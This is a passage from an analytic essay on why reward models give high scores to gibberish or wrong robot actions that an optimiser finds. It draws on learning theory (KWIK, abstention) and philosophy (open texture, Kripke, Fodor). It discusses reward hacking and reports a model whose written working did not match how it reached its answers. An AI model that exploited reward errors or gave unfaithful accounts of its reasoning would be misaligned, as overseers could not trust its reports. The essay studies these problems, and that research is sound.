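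But a well-chosen set of distributions can reveal a lot. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between the hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. Wald and colleagues studied linear classifiers on normally distributed data with m features that are misleading in this way. They proved that a classifier calibrated on more than 2m sufficiently varied distributions must give all of these features zero weight.

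This is the best formal support for the view, because here calibration removes the wrong concept instead of only flagging its errors. But with 1,000 misleading features, developers would need more than 2,000 suitably varied data sets, and real reward models are not linear in their inputs.

### Knows What It Knows

A model doesn't have to identify which of its scores are right if it can decline to give one. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define a strict version of this idea in *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK). The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. At each step an adversary picks any input, and the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then sees the true answer, possibly with noise. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the chance of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't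 know"s must also stay below a fixed limit, whatever inputs the adversary picks.

When H is finite and the answers have no noise, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all predict the same answer for a new input, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and discards the hypotheses that the true answer contradicts. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most |H| − 1 of them.

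In the tank story, H might contain only "tank" and "cloudy day". Both fit all the training photographs, so the learner would output "I don't know" for the first tank in sunshine, and the correct label would then show which hypothesis was right. Taylor (2016) lists this ability, which it calls inductive ambiguity identification, among the research problems of AI alignment, and cites KWIK as a precedent for such strong guarantees.

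The guarantee is attractive for reward models because it covers every input, including whatever an optimiser finds. Suppose the true reward were an exact weighted sum of the 8,192 numbers in LLaMA 70B's representation. With noise-free answers, the learner would need to say "I don't know" at most 8,192 times, because it can calculate the score of any representation that is a combination of earlier ones. With noisy answers, the limit that Li and colleagues give grows with d³/ε⁴, where d is the number of features, and 8,192³ is about 550 billion. The weighted-sum assumption also requires the representation to distinguish good answers from gibberish, since no set of weights could do so otherwise.

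How often a KWIK learner must say "I don't know" depends on what H contains. Suppose that a lock has 20 switches and opens at exactly one setting. Someone who always predicts that it will stay shut is wrong once. A KWIK learner may have to output "I don't know" 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) times, because any new setting could be the right one until the lock opens. For this reason, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for absolute certainty excessively strong.

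Rare bad responses pose the same problem. If H allows for a single bad response anywhere among the good ones, the learner can't certify any unlabelled response as good.

But H may not contain the truth, and Li and colleagues left open how to adapt their framework to that case. The surviving hypotheses could then agree on a wrong answer, and since the learner sees the correct answer only after outputting "I don't know", it might never receive evidence of the error.

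### Abstaining when an adversary picks the inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few errors. Their learner gets n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from any other distribution Q. It then produces a classifier and a list of conditions under which the classifier will abstain. With probability at least 1 − δ, it answers wrongly on at most 2e of the inputs from Q and abstains on at most e of the inputs from P, where

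e = √(8v ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and v is the VC dimension of the permitted classifiers. With v = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 1%, e is about 3.4%.

The method trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then looks for another permitted classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. This works because the true classifier is permitted and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the true classifier would disagree with it there, and the search would not have ended.

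The learner has to see the new inputs because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. That input may look unremarkable by itself, and the learner can tell only from the repeats that abstaining there matters. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that without unlabelled inputs, such learning is impossible even for intervals on a line. Restricting the permitted classifiers is equally important. If any labelling were permitted, some classifier would disagree with h about every input outside the training examples, and the learner would have no basis for deciding when to abstain.

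Learning with abstention requires more data than ordinary learning. Halving e takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in general.

They also can't promise that the learner will answer often on Q. Its abstention rate on Q is at most its rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. When KL-penalised training raised the share of E from one in a million to 55%, that distance was 0.55. The learner could then abstain on E and still answer nearly everything else. But a search that turns every output into gibberish makes the distance almost 1, so the learner may abstain on everything.

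If developers then optimise against the reward model and its abstentions together, the search produces a new Q, and the old guarantee no longer applies. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to cover a list of k new distributions by running the learner on an equal blend of them and P. The target for e must then shrink by a factor of k + 1, so the number of examples grows roughly with (k + 1)². Covering nine distributions would take about 100 times as many examples as an ordinary run.

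Later work concerns a stream in which ordinary and adversarial inputs arrive mixed together. In the model that *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced, an adversary can insert any number of inputs, the learner may abstain on those for free, and it sees the true label after every round. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, studied a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. In T rounds it makes at most

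v × log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

mistakes, and on average it abstains on no more than two ordinary inputs. With v = 10 and a million rounds, that is at most 480 mistakes, even if most of the inputs come from the adversary.

A learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution must make many more mistakes or needless abstentions than one that does. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) constructed a set of classifiers with a VC dimension of just 1. For any learner, there is a stream on which it averages at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 needless abstentions over a million rounds. Keeping the average below about one mistake can require nearly 16,000 needless abstentions.

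This is fairly encouraging for reward models, because developers can sample the starting policy as often as they like to learn what ordinary responses look like. But the guarantee still assumes that someone correctly labels every output, including the strange ones.

### Doubt without the concept

A model can know its limits without knowing much else. A model that always abstains is never wrong, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues also count abstentions on ordinary inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. Knowing its limits is easier for a small model that knows no Māori, and can simply answer "I don't know", than for a model that knows some and has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

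OpenAI also compared two of its 2025 models on a test of factual questions. The models answered similar shares correctly, 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. Knowing facts and knowing which facts one knows seem to be partly separate abilities.

Calibration alone is even less demanding. Wald and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly calibrated on a single distribution by always predicting the average, as the reward model with the set E did. *Calibeating* describes Foster and Vohra's 1998 proof that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather turns out to be, without knowing any meteorology.

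Robometer shows how easily this can mislead. It gave the starting policy's successes and wrong-drawer failures an average success probability of 0.63, and 55% of these attempts had succeeded. Robometer could hardly tell the successes from the failures, and its average was close because the robot happened to open the right drawer about half the time.

Requiring a model to abstain on unfamiliar inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because a novelty detector can identify those inputs without any information about the classifier's task. One version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method decides where to abstain without using labels, and it works with any classifier. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always difficult. Anyone who understands prime numbers can confidently say that a thousand-digit number ending in 4 isn't prime, even if nobody has ever written it down.

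Learning a concept also does not teach a model to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far their internal features were from those of the training examples. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that separate cats from dogs.

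The tank story is a harder counterexample. The network that had learned to detect clouds could be given a novelty detector that rejects any combination of scenery and weather missing from the training photographs. The resulting system would classify cloudy tanks and sunny forests correctly, and abstain on sunny tanks and cloudy forests. It would still be detecting clouds, even though it would be accurate on ordinary inputs and never confidently wrong on the others.

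### The concept without doubt

People can also have a concept and be confidently wrong. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and the brain fills the gap with whatever surrounds it. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) used special glasses to show people two striped discs, one centred on a blind spot. They asked people to pick the disc whose stripes ran all the way across, without a small patch of perpendicular stripes in the middle. When both looked continuous, the sensible choice was the disc outside the blind spot, because only the other could be hiding a patch, but people favoured the disc in the blind spot by about 15%.

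Filling-in probably doesn't explain all of that, because a second experiment found a bias of 6.6% at a control location above the blind spot, compared with 12.5% at the blind spot itself. But when Ehinger and colleagues asked people to pick the disc that did contain a patch, the preference reversed, as expected if people trusted the filled-in stripes more than the stripes they had seen.

Hearing seems to work similarly. In *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion*, researchers played people examples of tones that seem continuous because noise covers the gaps, but the listeners still didn't notice the illusion when it happened during the experiment. Other results suggest that people have better self-knowledge. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that people were less confident about partly hidden shapes than about fully visible ones.

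Nobody would conclude from the blind spot that these people don't know what a continuous stripe is. A defender of the view can again reply that people would correct themselves once someone explained the trick. But this replaces the original condition, that people feel some doubt when they make the error, with the weaker one Allen proposed, that they can discover and correct it.

### Unsure of the answer, or unsure what people want

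When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that annotators will prefer one response, we can't tell from that number alone whether annotators would split evenly or the model has no basis for predicting their choice.

KWIK learning separates uncertainty about a probability from the randomness of the outcome. In an example by Li, Littman and Walsh, the learner has to state the probability that a biased coin will land heads. It outputs "I don't know" for the first (1/2ε²) × ln(2/δ) tosses and then gives its estimate. To be within five percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it needs 738 tosses. If it then answers 50%, it has very little doubt about the coin's bias, even though it can't predict the next toss.

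When a model is unsure whether a robot opened the middle drawer, the doubt is about its own judgement, and a better camera angle would resolve it. But a model could learn every medical fact about a patient with severe brain damage and still be unsure whether to switch off life support, because people disagree or haven't thought about the question. (Some such questions may have no settled answer.) A model that accurately reports an even split has understood something about what people want, so it would be a mistake to count its 50% as ignorance or to make it abstain until it became more confident.

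### A better version of the view

Allen's conditions and the definition of calibration can be combined. A model has the target concept, relative to a named set of distributions, if

1. it scores most ordinary inputs correctly without abstaining,
2. on each distribution in the set, the scores it does give are right about as often as it reports, and
3. when it abstains, learning the answers to a few such cases lets it judge many others correctly.

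The named set should include the outputs of any search that developers plan to run. The model that always abstains fails the first condition. The cloud detector fails the third, because labeling one sunny photograph as containing a tank only adds one more memorized example. With the same label, a KWIK learner whose remaining hypotheses were "tank" and "cloudy day" would drop the second and classify all the other sunny tanks correctly. People with blind spots satisfy the second condition in normal viewing, because the other eye usually sees what the blind spot misses, but not with displays that exploit the blind spot.

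Skywork's reward model fails the second condition if the set includes the gibberish that unpenalised reinforcement learning found. Robometer fails it for recordings of wrong-drawer failures, which it gave an average success probability of 0.61. Neither result shows whether the error is semantic or structural, because a model would be confident in these cases whether it had the wrong concept or its reward head had turned a correct judgement into a bad score.

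A reward model's uncertainty could be more informative than its confidence if testers control for novelty by collecting good and bad responses that are equally unlike the training data. A model that only detected novelty would abstain on both. If a reward model confidently gave the good responses high scores and was uncertain only about the bad ones, it would have to be tracking something related to quality. To run this test on the set E, testers would need both members of E and strange but good responses from outside it. Only a strong search is likely to find the members of E.

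## Whether there is a fact about which goal was meant and which was learned

Someone collecting strange but good responses for such a test has to decide which strange responses are good. The distinction between semantic and structural errors depends on this being possible, because both are wrong scores, and a score can be wrong only if there is a right one. It also depends on the reward model having one definite concept, which either is or isn't the target concept. Philosophers have raised serious doubts about both assumptions, though their examples mostly involve cats, sums and frogs rather than reward models.

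### Cases that past use doesn't settle

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say if the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species? Nothing people have said or done about cats answers this, because they never had to consider such an animal. Waismann called this feature of words open texture. Drawing on Waismann, *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

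Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which we can remove by setting a rule. If it's unclear who counts as tall, for example, we can agree on a height. The researchers who trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet did something similar when they counted the drawer as open once it had moved at least 54 mm. But suppose the robot cuts the front off the drawer without moving it. The attempt counts as a failure under the rule, even though the drawer's contents can now be reached. The ordinary use of "open" probably doesn't settle whether the robot opened the drawer. The researchers could add a rule for this case, but open texture would remain, because they can't write rules for possibilities they haven't imagined.

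This sometimes happens with everyday words. Shapiro and Roberts repeat Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", which worked well as long as the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. When technology separated these roles, it became fruitless to ask which woman was the real mother. Speakers can choose one answer, let the word have several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

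If the right answer for some input is open in this way, a high score for it is neither a semantic nor a structural error, because no score would have been correct. The score can still do harm, because a reward model has to output a number even where people can leave the question open, and an optimiser may then select an answer whose high score is an accident of training.

How often this happens is harder to say. Waismann thought that even "gold" has open texture, since someone might find a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers reply that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, so science will settle such cases. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. A cook, for example, groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. "Good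 answer" seems much closer to the cook's kind of category than to a scientific one. "Correct answer" in mathematics probably leaves very few cases undecided.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters here because a high score can be an error only if there is a fact about which goal was meant and which was learned. If there is such a fact but nobody knows it, the score may well be an error of one kind or the other, although no test could currently show it.

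### When a goal comes apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong studies what an AI system should do when there is a gap like this in its goal. He uses the term "model splintering" for when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. For instance, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, but the more accurate van der Waals equation treats each gas differently, so "a litre of gas" splinters into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. A goal stated in terms of a concept that splinters becomes unclear too.

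Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. A decade later Yugoslavia had broken up and its communist party no longer existed, so this person had to choose between loyalties that had seemed to belong together. The preferences had been strong, but they had never covered that situation. Another example adapts Yudkowsky's story about workers who sort blue, furred eggs containing vanadium from smooth red cubes containing palladium. Armstrong adds a red, furred egg that contains vanadium. If the factory sorts the objects to get vanadium, the new egg clearly belongs with the blue ones. Someone who knew only the sorted examples, and not what the factory does with them, could not tell where to put it.

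Armstrong uses "concept extrapolation" to mean carrying a concept from one model of the world to the next. The aim isn't to find a definition that covers every possible universe. People extend their moral rules of thumb when they meet something new, and Armstrong thinks an AI system could do the same if it could detect when a concept splinters and either extend it sensibly or ask for help. But there may be several sensible extensions, in which case the system or its designers would be choosing one rather than discovering a fact.

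More feedback helps when an AI system can't determine the right answer but people could easily provide it. Armstrong points out that more feedback won't be enough when people's own preferences are undefined. The debate about semantic and structural errors applies only to the first case.

A sorting robot doesn't need a full theory of its categories if workers remove the odd objects before it sees them. Strong search against a reward model instead finds odd responses, which the model then has to rate. A reward model used this way therefore needs concept extrapolation much more than one that only rates ordinary answers.

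### Gibberish is not an open question

Developers might use open texture as an excuse. They could argue that annotators never compared GPT-5's answers with long strings of repeated fragments, so perhaps nothing settled which was better.

But a case can be new without being open. People usually understand the sentences they read, even though most are new to them. Someone who asks about the worst part of being a graduate student and gets a page of repeated fragments will say, without needing more information, that it doesn't answer the question, and nobody is likely to disagree. The wrong drawer is also a clear case, since the instruction named the middle one. Waismann's cat is different because speakers would hesitate or disagree even after learning everything about the animal.

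The designers wanted high scores only for good answers, so they didn't want gibberish to score highly, even if it isn't an answer at all. This meets the objection that gibberish can't be a worse answer than GPT-5's because it isn't an answer. The objection has some basis, since Shapiro and Roberts trace some open texture to failed presuppositions, and "good answer" presupposes an answer.

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) make it harder to separate open cases from clear ones. They argue that any rule we give a machine can be read in an unlimited number of ways, and that some of these readings fit the rule even though we dislike them. One of their examples is the flying wedge, an early American football tactic in which players linked arms and charged in a V ahead of the ball carrier. The rules allowed it at first, but it was dangerous and made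 games dull, so rule-makers banned it. It would be odd to say that players who used the wedge before the ban had misunderstood football.

Another of their examples is Yudkowsky's machine that fixes people's faces in a smile. Nobody needs a new rule to know that the machine has got it wrong. Even if a rule has infinitely many possible readings, most of them may be plainly mistaken.

### Plus and quus

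In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that someone means one thing and not another, a question that threatens even the clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022, revised November 2026) sets out the argument.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (There is some such limit for everyone, so the exact figure doesn't matter.) You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5 if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have. According to the sceptic, you used to mean a different function, called quus:

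x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the sums you have ever done fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic accepts your arithmetic and your memory, lets you appeal to any fact about your past behaviour and state of mind, and asks which of these facts made it the case that you meant plus. If you reply that you had learned a general instruction, such as "put the two piles together and count", the sceptic can give "count" a strange meaning in the same way. Kripke considers other candidates, including mental images and special feelings of understanding, and thinks they all fail. The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact.

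Kripke calls the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and offers a way to avoid it on Wittgenstein's behalf. On this proposal, we may say that Jones means addition by "plus" even if nothing about Jones alone makes it true. Jones's answers have to agree with the community's in enough cases, and the wrong ones should look like slips in the community's own procedure and rarely be as bizarre as 5.

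"Good response or member of E" is the reward-model equivalent of Kripke's "quus". The redescription argument uses it to show that the model may have the wrong concept. Kripke's argument goes further and suggests that no fact makes either description of the model correct. His argument also applies to the annotators. If nothing makes it true that a reward model learned "good response", it's hard to see what makes it true that the annotators meant "good response" when they made their choices. So nobody can use Kripke's argument to conclude that the reward model's concept is indeterminate while the designers' goal is clear.

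To call the gibberish's score a mistake, we therefore need some reply to Kripke, but a modest one is enough. People agree that gibberish is a bad answer, so we can call the score wrong even on the community proposal. It is much harder to say whether the reward model had the right concept when it gave that score, and the replies to Kripke lead to different answers.

### Dispositions

A natural reply is that what you mean depends on how you are disposed to answer, even for sums you have never seen. On this view, if you would have answered 125, you meant plus. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) treats it as indisputable that past use and conscious experience can't fix meaning, but considers Kripke's rejection of dispositions much more controversial.

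The first problem is that your dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and quus then fits all your dispositions.

Blackburn replies that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, you might have a disposition that covers sums you could never reach. Boghossian answers that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't show that you have the potential to be world champion.

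Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains a neater solution from the philosopher Jared Warren. Adding two huge numbers takes a long series of small steps, each of which adds two digits and perhaps a carried 1. You are disposed to do each step correctly, even if you would never finish them all, and Warren counts this chain of dispositions as a disposition to give the sum.

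Finitude is a minor problem for reward models, because a reward model accepts texts only up to a certain length and its weights determine a score for every possible text within that limit.

The second problem is error, and it matters much more here. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If meaning is just a matter of dispositions, then Smith means some function for which 28 is the right answer, rather than addition, and hasn't made a mistake. On this view, no one could make a mistake that they were disposed to make.

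The view that both kinds of error are failures to learn the concept has this consequence for reward models. Its third premise is that a model has whichever concept matches how the model sorts every case, which is the simplest dispositional theory applied to a machine. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, says that Kripke decisively refuted this simple version. The premise could still be true of reward models, because they are much simpler than people. But its defenders would have to argue for it rather than present it as a plain fact about concepts.

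### Normal situations

Warren tries to make room for error by counting only what people do in normal situations, when nothing is interfering with their thinking. Answers Jones gives while drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals don't count. Jones means addition if, in normal situations, Jones gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases and the proportion of other answers approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. Warren has to explain what counts as interference without mentioning what Jones means, so he appeals to the circumstances in which human thinking evolved and developed. Oxygen affects how we think, for example, but it doesn't interfere, because our ancestors always breathed it.

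This approach seems to suit reward models. The training distribution is an obvious candidate for their normal situations, and developers can describe it without saying what the model means. The reward model with the set E would then mean "good response", because it scores nearly all normal inputs correctly. An input from E would be like a sum attempted while drunk, so the error would be structural.

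Several meanings can pass Warren's test at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones's disposition to give the sum is consistent with Jones meaning addition and answering correctly, but also with Jones meaning some function like quus and repeatedly answering incorrectly. To exclude the second possibility, the description of a normal situation would have to rule out infinitely many quus-like meanings. It's hard to see how it could do that without stating that Jones means addition, which is what it was supposed to explain.

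Berg's example is a function that works like quus on every attempt whose number is prime, and like plus on all the others. Primes make up 25% of the first 100 numbers but less than 8% of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. So if Jones always gives the sum, the proportion of answers that conflict with Berg's function also falls towards zero. Jones therefore passes both the test for meaning addition and the test for meaning Berg's function.

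The set E works in much the same way. "Good response" and "good response or member of E" differ on one in a million of the starting policy's responses, so requiring agreement in the overwhelming majority of cases can't separate them. If anything, that requirement favours the second description, which matches the reward model's scores every time.

Systematic mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose someone who, like Hilary Putnam, can't tell elms from beeches calls both "elm", even when sober and in good light. Warren's test implies that this person means "elm or beech", although they would agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one. Warren admits that some errors may occur even in normal situations. Berg replies that if dispositions in normal situations determine what a person means, nothing makes those answers errors.

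Guardo asks why a sober person's dispositions should determine meaning rather than a drunk person's, and argues that dispositional theories can't justify the preference. The parallel question for reward models is why scores on ordinary responses should count for more than scores on the responses an optimiser finds. Developers can say that they trained the model on ordinary responses, which explains where its dispositions came from but is a weak reason to ignore its scores on other responses if they intend to use the model for search.

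Some philosophers have tried to defend dispositions by saying that something can mask them. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped. Perhaps a reward model is similarly disposed to score gibberish correctly, but something masks the disposition. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that this defence fails for people, because at least some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. The objection is even more serious for a reward model, because fixed weights in one network cause both its good and bad scores. To answer it, someone would have to find the part of the network that recognises good answers and show that a separate part, such as the reward head, interferes.

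### Simpler meanings

David Lewis accepted the obvious answer to the sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding means doing something different. He defended it with a theory on which some properties are more natural than others, and a word refers to the most natural property that fits the way people use it. Neither plus nor quus is as natural as electric charge, but quadding is, in Lewis's phrase, "worse by a disjunction".

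"Good response or member of E" is also worse because it contains a disjunction, so Lewis's theory gives us reason to say that the reward model learned "good response" and has a defect. "Opened a drawer" contains no disjunction, and it fits Robometer's scores better than "opened the requested drawer". The theory therefore seems to imply that the error on E is structural and the wrong-drawer error is semantic, without any appeal to normal situations.

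Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other critics say that you know at once that 125 fits what you meant by "plus", and don't have to infer it from how natural the alternatives are. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of what people mean, but it doesn't affect reward models, which make no claims about what they mean. Critics also complain that the theory makes meaning depend too much on the structure of the world and too little on the speaker.

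It is also unclear whose idea of naturalness should count when the theory is applied to reward models. For Lewis, naturalness is objective, and the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics. By that standard, "long response" is far more natural than "good response", which is a messy combination of accuracy, tone and usefulness, so the theory would favor "long response" whenever the two fitted the scores about equally well. James Shaw has proposed a version of the theory that uses our everyday notions of regularity and uniformity. His version doesn't depend on physics, but it counts a concept as simple only because people find it so.

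The theory also needs a standard for weighing simplicity against accuracy. "Good response" is a simple description that doesn't match the reward model's scores perfectly, so we have to decide how many mismatches to accept before we prefer a more complicated one. Lewis doesn't give a number, and there probably isn't a right one.

Lewis's theory and Kripke's community proposal also differ over high scores for gibberish. If these scores are scattered exceptions to a simple pattern, Lewis can treat them as defects. Under Kripke's proposal, a speaker can make mistakes that look like slips, but bizarre ones count against the speaker, and few mistakes seem more bizarre than preferring gibberish to GPT-5's answer. Robometer's confusion of two drawers looks more like a careless person's slip. Kripke's proposal allows an occasional bizarre answer, so the verdict on the gibberish depends on how often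 such answers occur, which depends on how hard someone searches for them.

### The frog and the pellet

The problem of error arises even without language or arithmetic. A frog snaps at passing flies, and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter flicks past it. We could say that the frog mistakes the pellets for flies, or that its visual system signals "small dark thing moving", which is true of a pellet.

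If an internal signal represents whatever reliably causes it, then the frog's signal represents "fly or pellet", because flies and pellets both cause it, and the frog is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It affects any theory on which a signal's causes determine what it represents, because whatever causes an apparent mistake becomes part of the meaning.

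Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, look to what a mechanism is for. Frogs inherited their snapping mechanism because it helped their ancestors eat, and pellets never fed any of those ancestors, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't determine whether the mechanism is for catching flies or for catching small dark things. If nearly all the small dark things in the ancestral pond were flies, a frog that hunted small dark things would have eaten just as well as one that hunted flies.

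For reward models, training takes the place of evolution, and Fodor's objection carries over. Training favours weights that predict annotators' choices on sampled responses. If the samples contain no member of E, "good response" and "good response or member of E" predict those choices equally well, so the training history doesn't favour either. Robometer's history is a little more informative, because its developers trained it to report no progress when a recording didn't match the instruction. In one sense, then, its function was to distinguish requested actions from others. By that standard, it misrepresents the opening of the wrong drawer, though judged by its scores alone, it correctly represents that a drawer has opened.

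The designers' intentions establish that the scores for gibberish are errors, just as a slow clock is wrong because people made it to tell the time. But we can't tell from those intentions which kind of error the scores are, because a clock can be wrong without having learned anything.

Fodor's own solution compares what would happen if each response disappeared. He would say that pellets set off the frog's signal only because flies do, whereas flies would still set it off if pellets didn't, so the response to pellets is the mistake. Critics reply that if the frog can't tell flies from pellets, it could hardly lose one response without losing the other.

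The comparison is easier with a reward model, because researchers can retrain it. They could train away the high scores for gibberish and check whether the model still ranked ordinary answers well. Then, in another copy of the original model, they could train away the ability to rank ordinary answers and check whether gibberish still scored highly. If the ranking survived the first change but the high gibberish scores disappeared with the second, Fodor's test would count those scores as the mistake. But retraining changes many weights at once, so the results might reflect the training procedure rather than how the original model's responses depended on each other.

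### A rule written in the prompt

With most concepts, we can doubt both what the goal was and what the model learned. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, largely removed doubt about the goal by writing the rule into the prompt. They gave language models two numbers of equal length and a procedure for adding them. At each step, the model should add the last digits and any carried 1, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, and remove the last digit from both numbers. For 95 + 17, the model writes 2 and carries 1 in the first step, then writes 1 and carries 1 in the second. No digits remain, so the carried 1 goes in front, giving 112. The models had to write out every intermediate state and then the sum.

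Barman and colleagues used 100 problems at each length. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero. These are open models, not the strongest available, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the results don't show what the best models can do.

The decline alone doesn't show that Qwen3 failed to grasp the rule. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many steps as a five-digit one. If slips were independent and equally likely at every step, a model that got 90% of the short sums right would get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the long ones right. Qwen3's 39% isn't far below that, so most of its decline could be a failure of performance rather than competence. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama, which got none right, so something else must have gone wrong there.

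The intermediate states are more revealing. Only 24 of Qwen3's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct execution of the rule. In one example, the model had to add 55,900 and 40,560. It removed the digits properly but wrote 0 as the result of every step, so its final state would have given 100,000. It then stated the correct sum, 96,460. Over all lengths, its carried digit was right in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. (An appendix says that even more lenient scoring finds no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 24. On either count, most of the correct sums didn't come from the written procedure.)

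So Qwen3 often reached the right answer by some route other than the one it wrote down. A marker who saw only the final sums would have concluded that it was following the rule. It may still have been adding, as a pupil might do a sum in their head and then fill in the working carelessly. A reward model usually provides only the final score, so anyone testing it also sees only the result.

Barman and colleagues say the plus and quus problem predicts a collapse on longer numbers. This seems to misread Kripke, whose argument applies just as well to a calculator that never makes a mistake. If Qwen3 had added every pair of 35-digit numbers correctly, the sceptic would have asked about 36 digits. The experiment is still informative, because the intermediate states show something about how the model gets its answers and so rule out some of the procedures it might have been following.

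Barman and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of up to 20 digits. It got 76% of new sums of that size right, but none that were one or two digits longer. When they added a signal marking each digit's column, those figures rose to 92% and 73%, and the model got 34% right at three or four digits beyond its training. The signal didn't tell the model how to carry, and they attribute the gain to an inductive bias. This resembles Lewis's reply to the sceptic, except that the engineers, rather than the structure of the world, made one way of going on more natural than the others.

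## Whether exploited errors are accidents or learned patterns

Retraining a model with a different random seed gives another kind of evidence about whether an error is structural or semantic, though the inferences drawn from it are unreliable. The seed is a number that sets details such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples, so changing it changes the final weights. An error that disappears when developers change the seed looks like an accident of one network, which suggests that it is structural. If every network trained on the same data makes the error, they have probably all learned some pattern other than the target concept, which would make the error semantic. The experiments behind these inferences are still informative, and the best ones use pictures.

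### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Researchers had mostly treated such examples as bugs, caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them come from patterns that really predict the labels.

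Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f of the picture, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every picture. Ears are probably a useful and robust feature for recognising cats. A faint texture might predict "cat" just as well without being robust, because an attacker can reverse it invisibly. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it gives a network no reason to prefer the ears.

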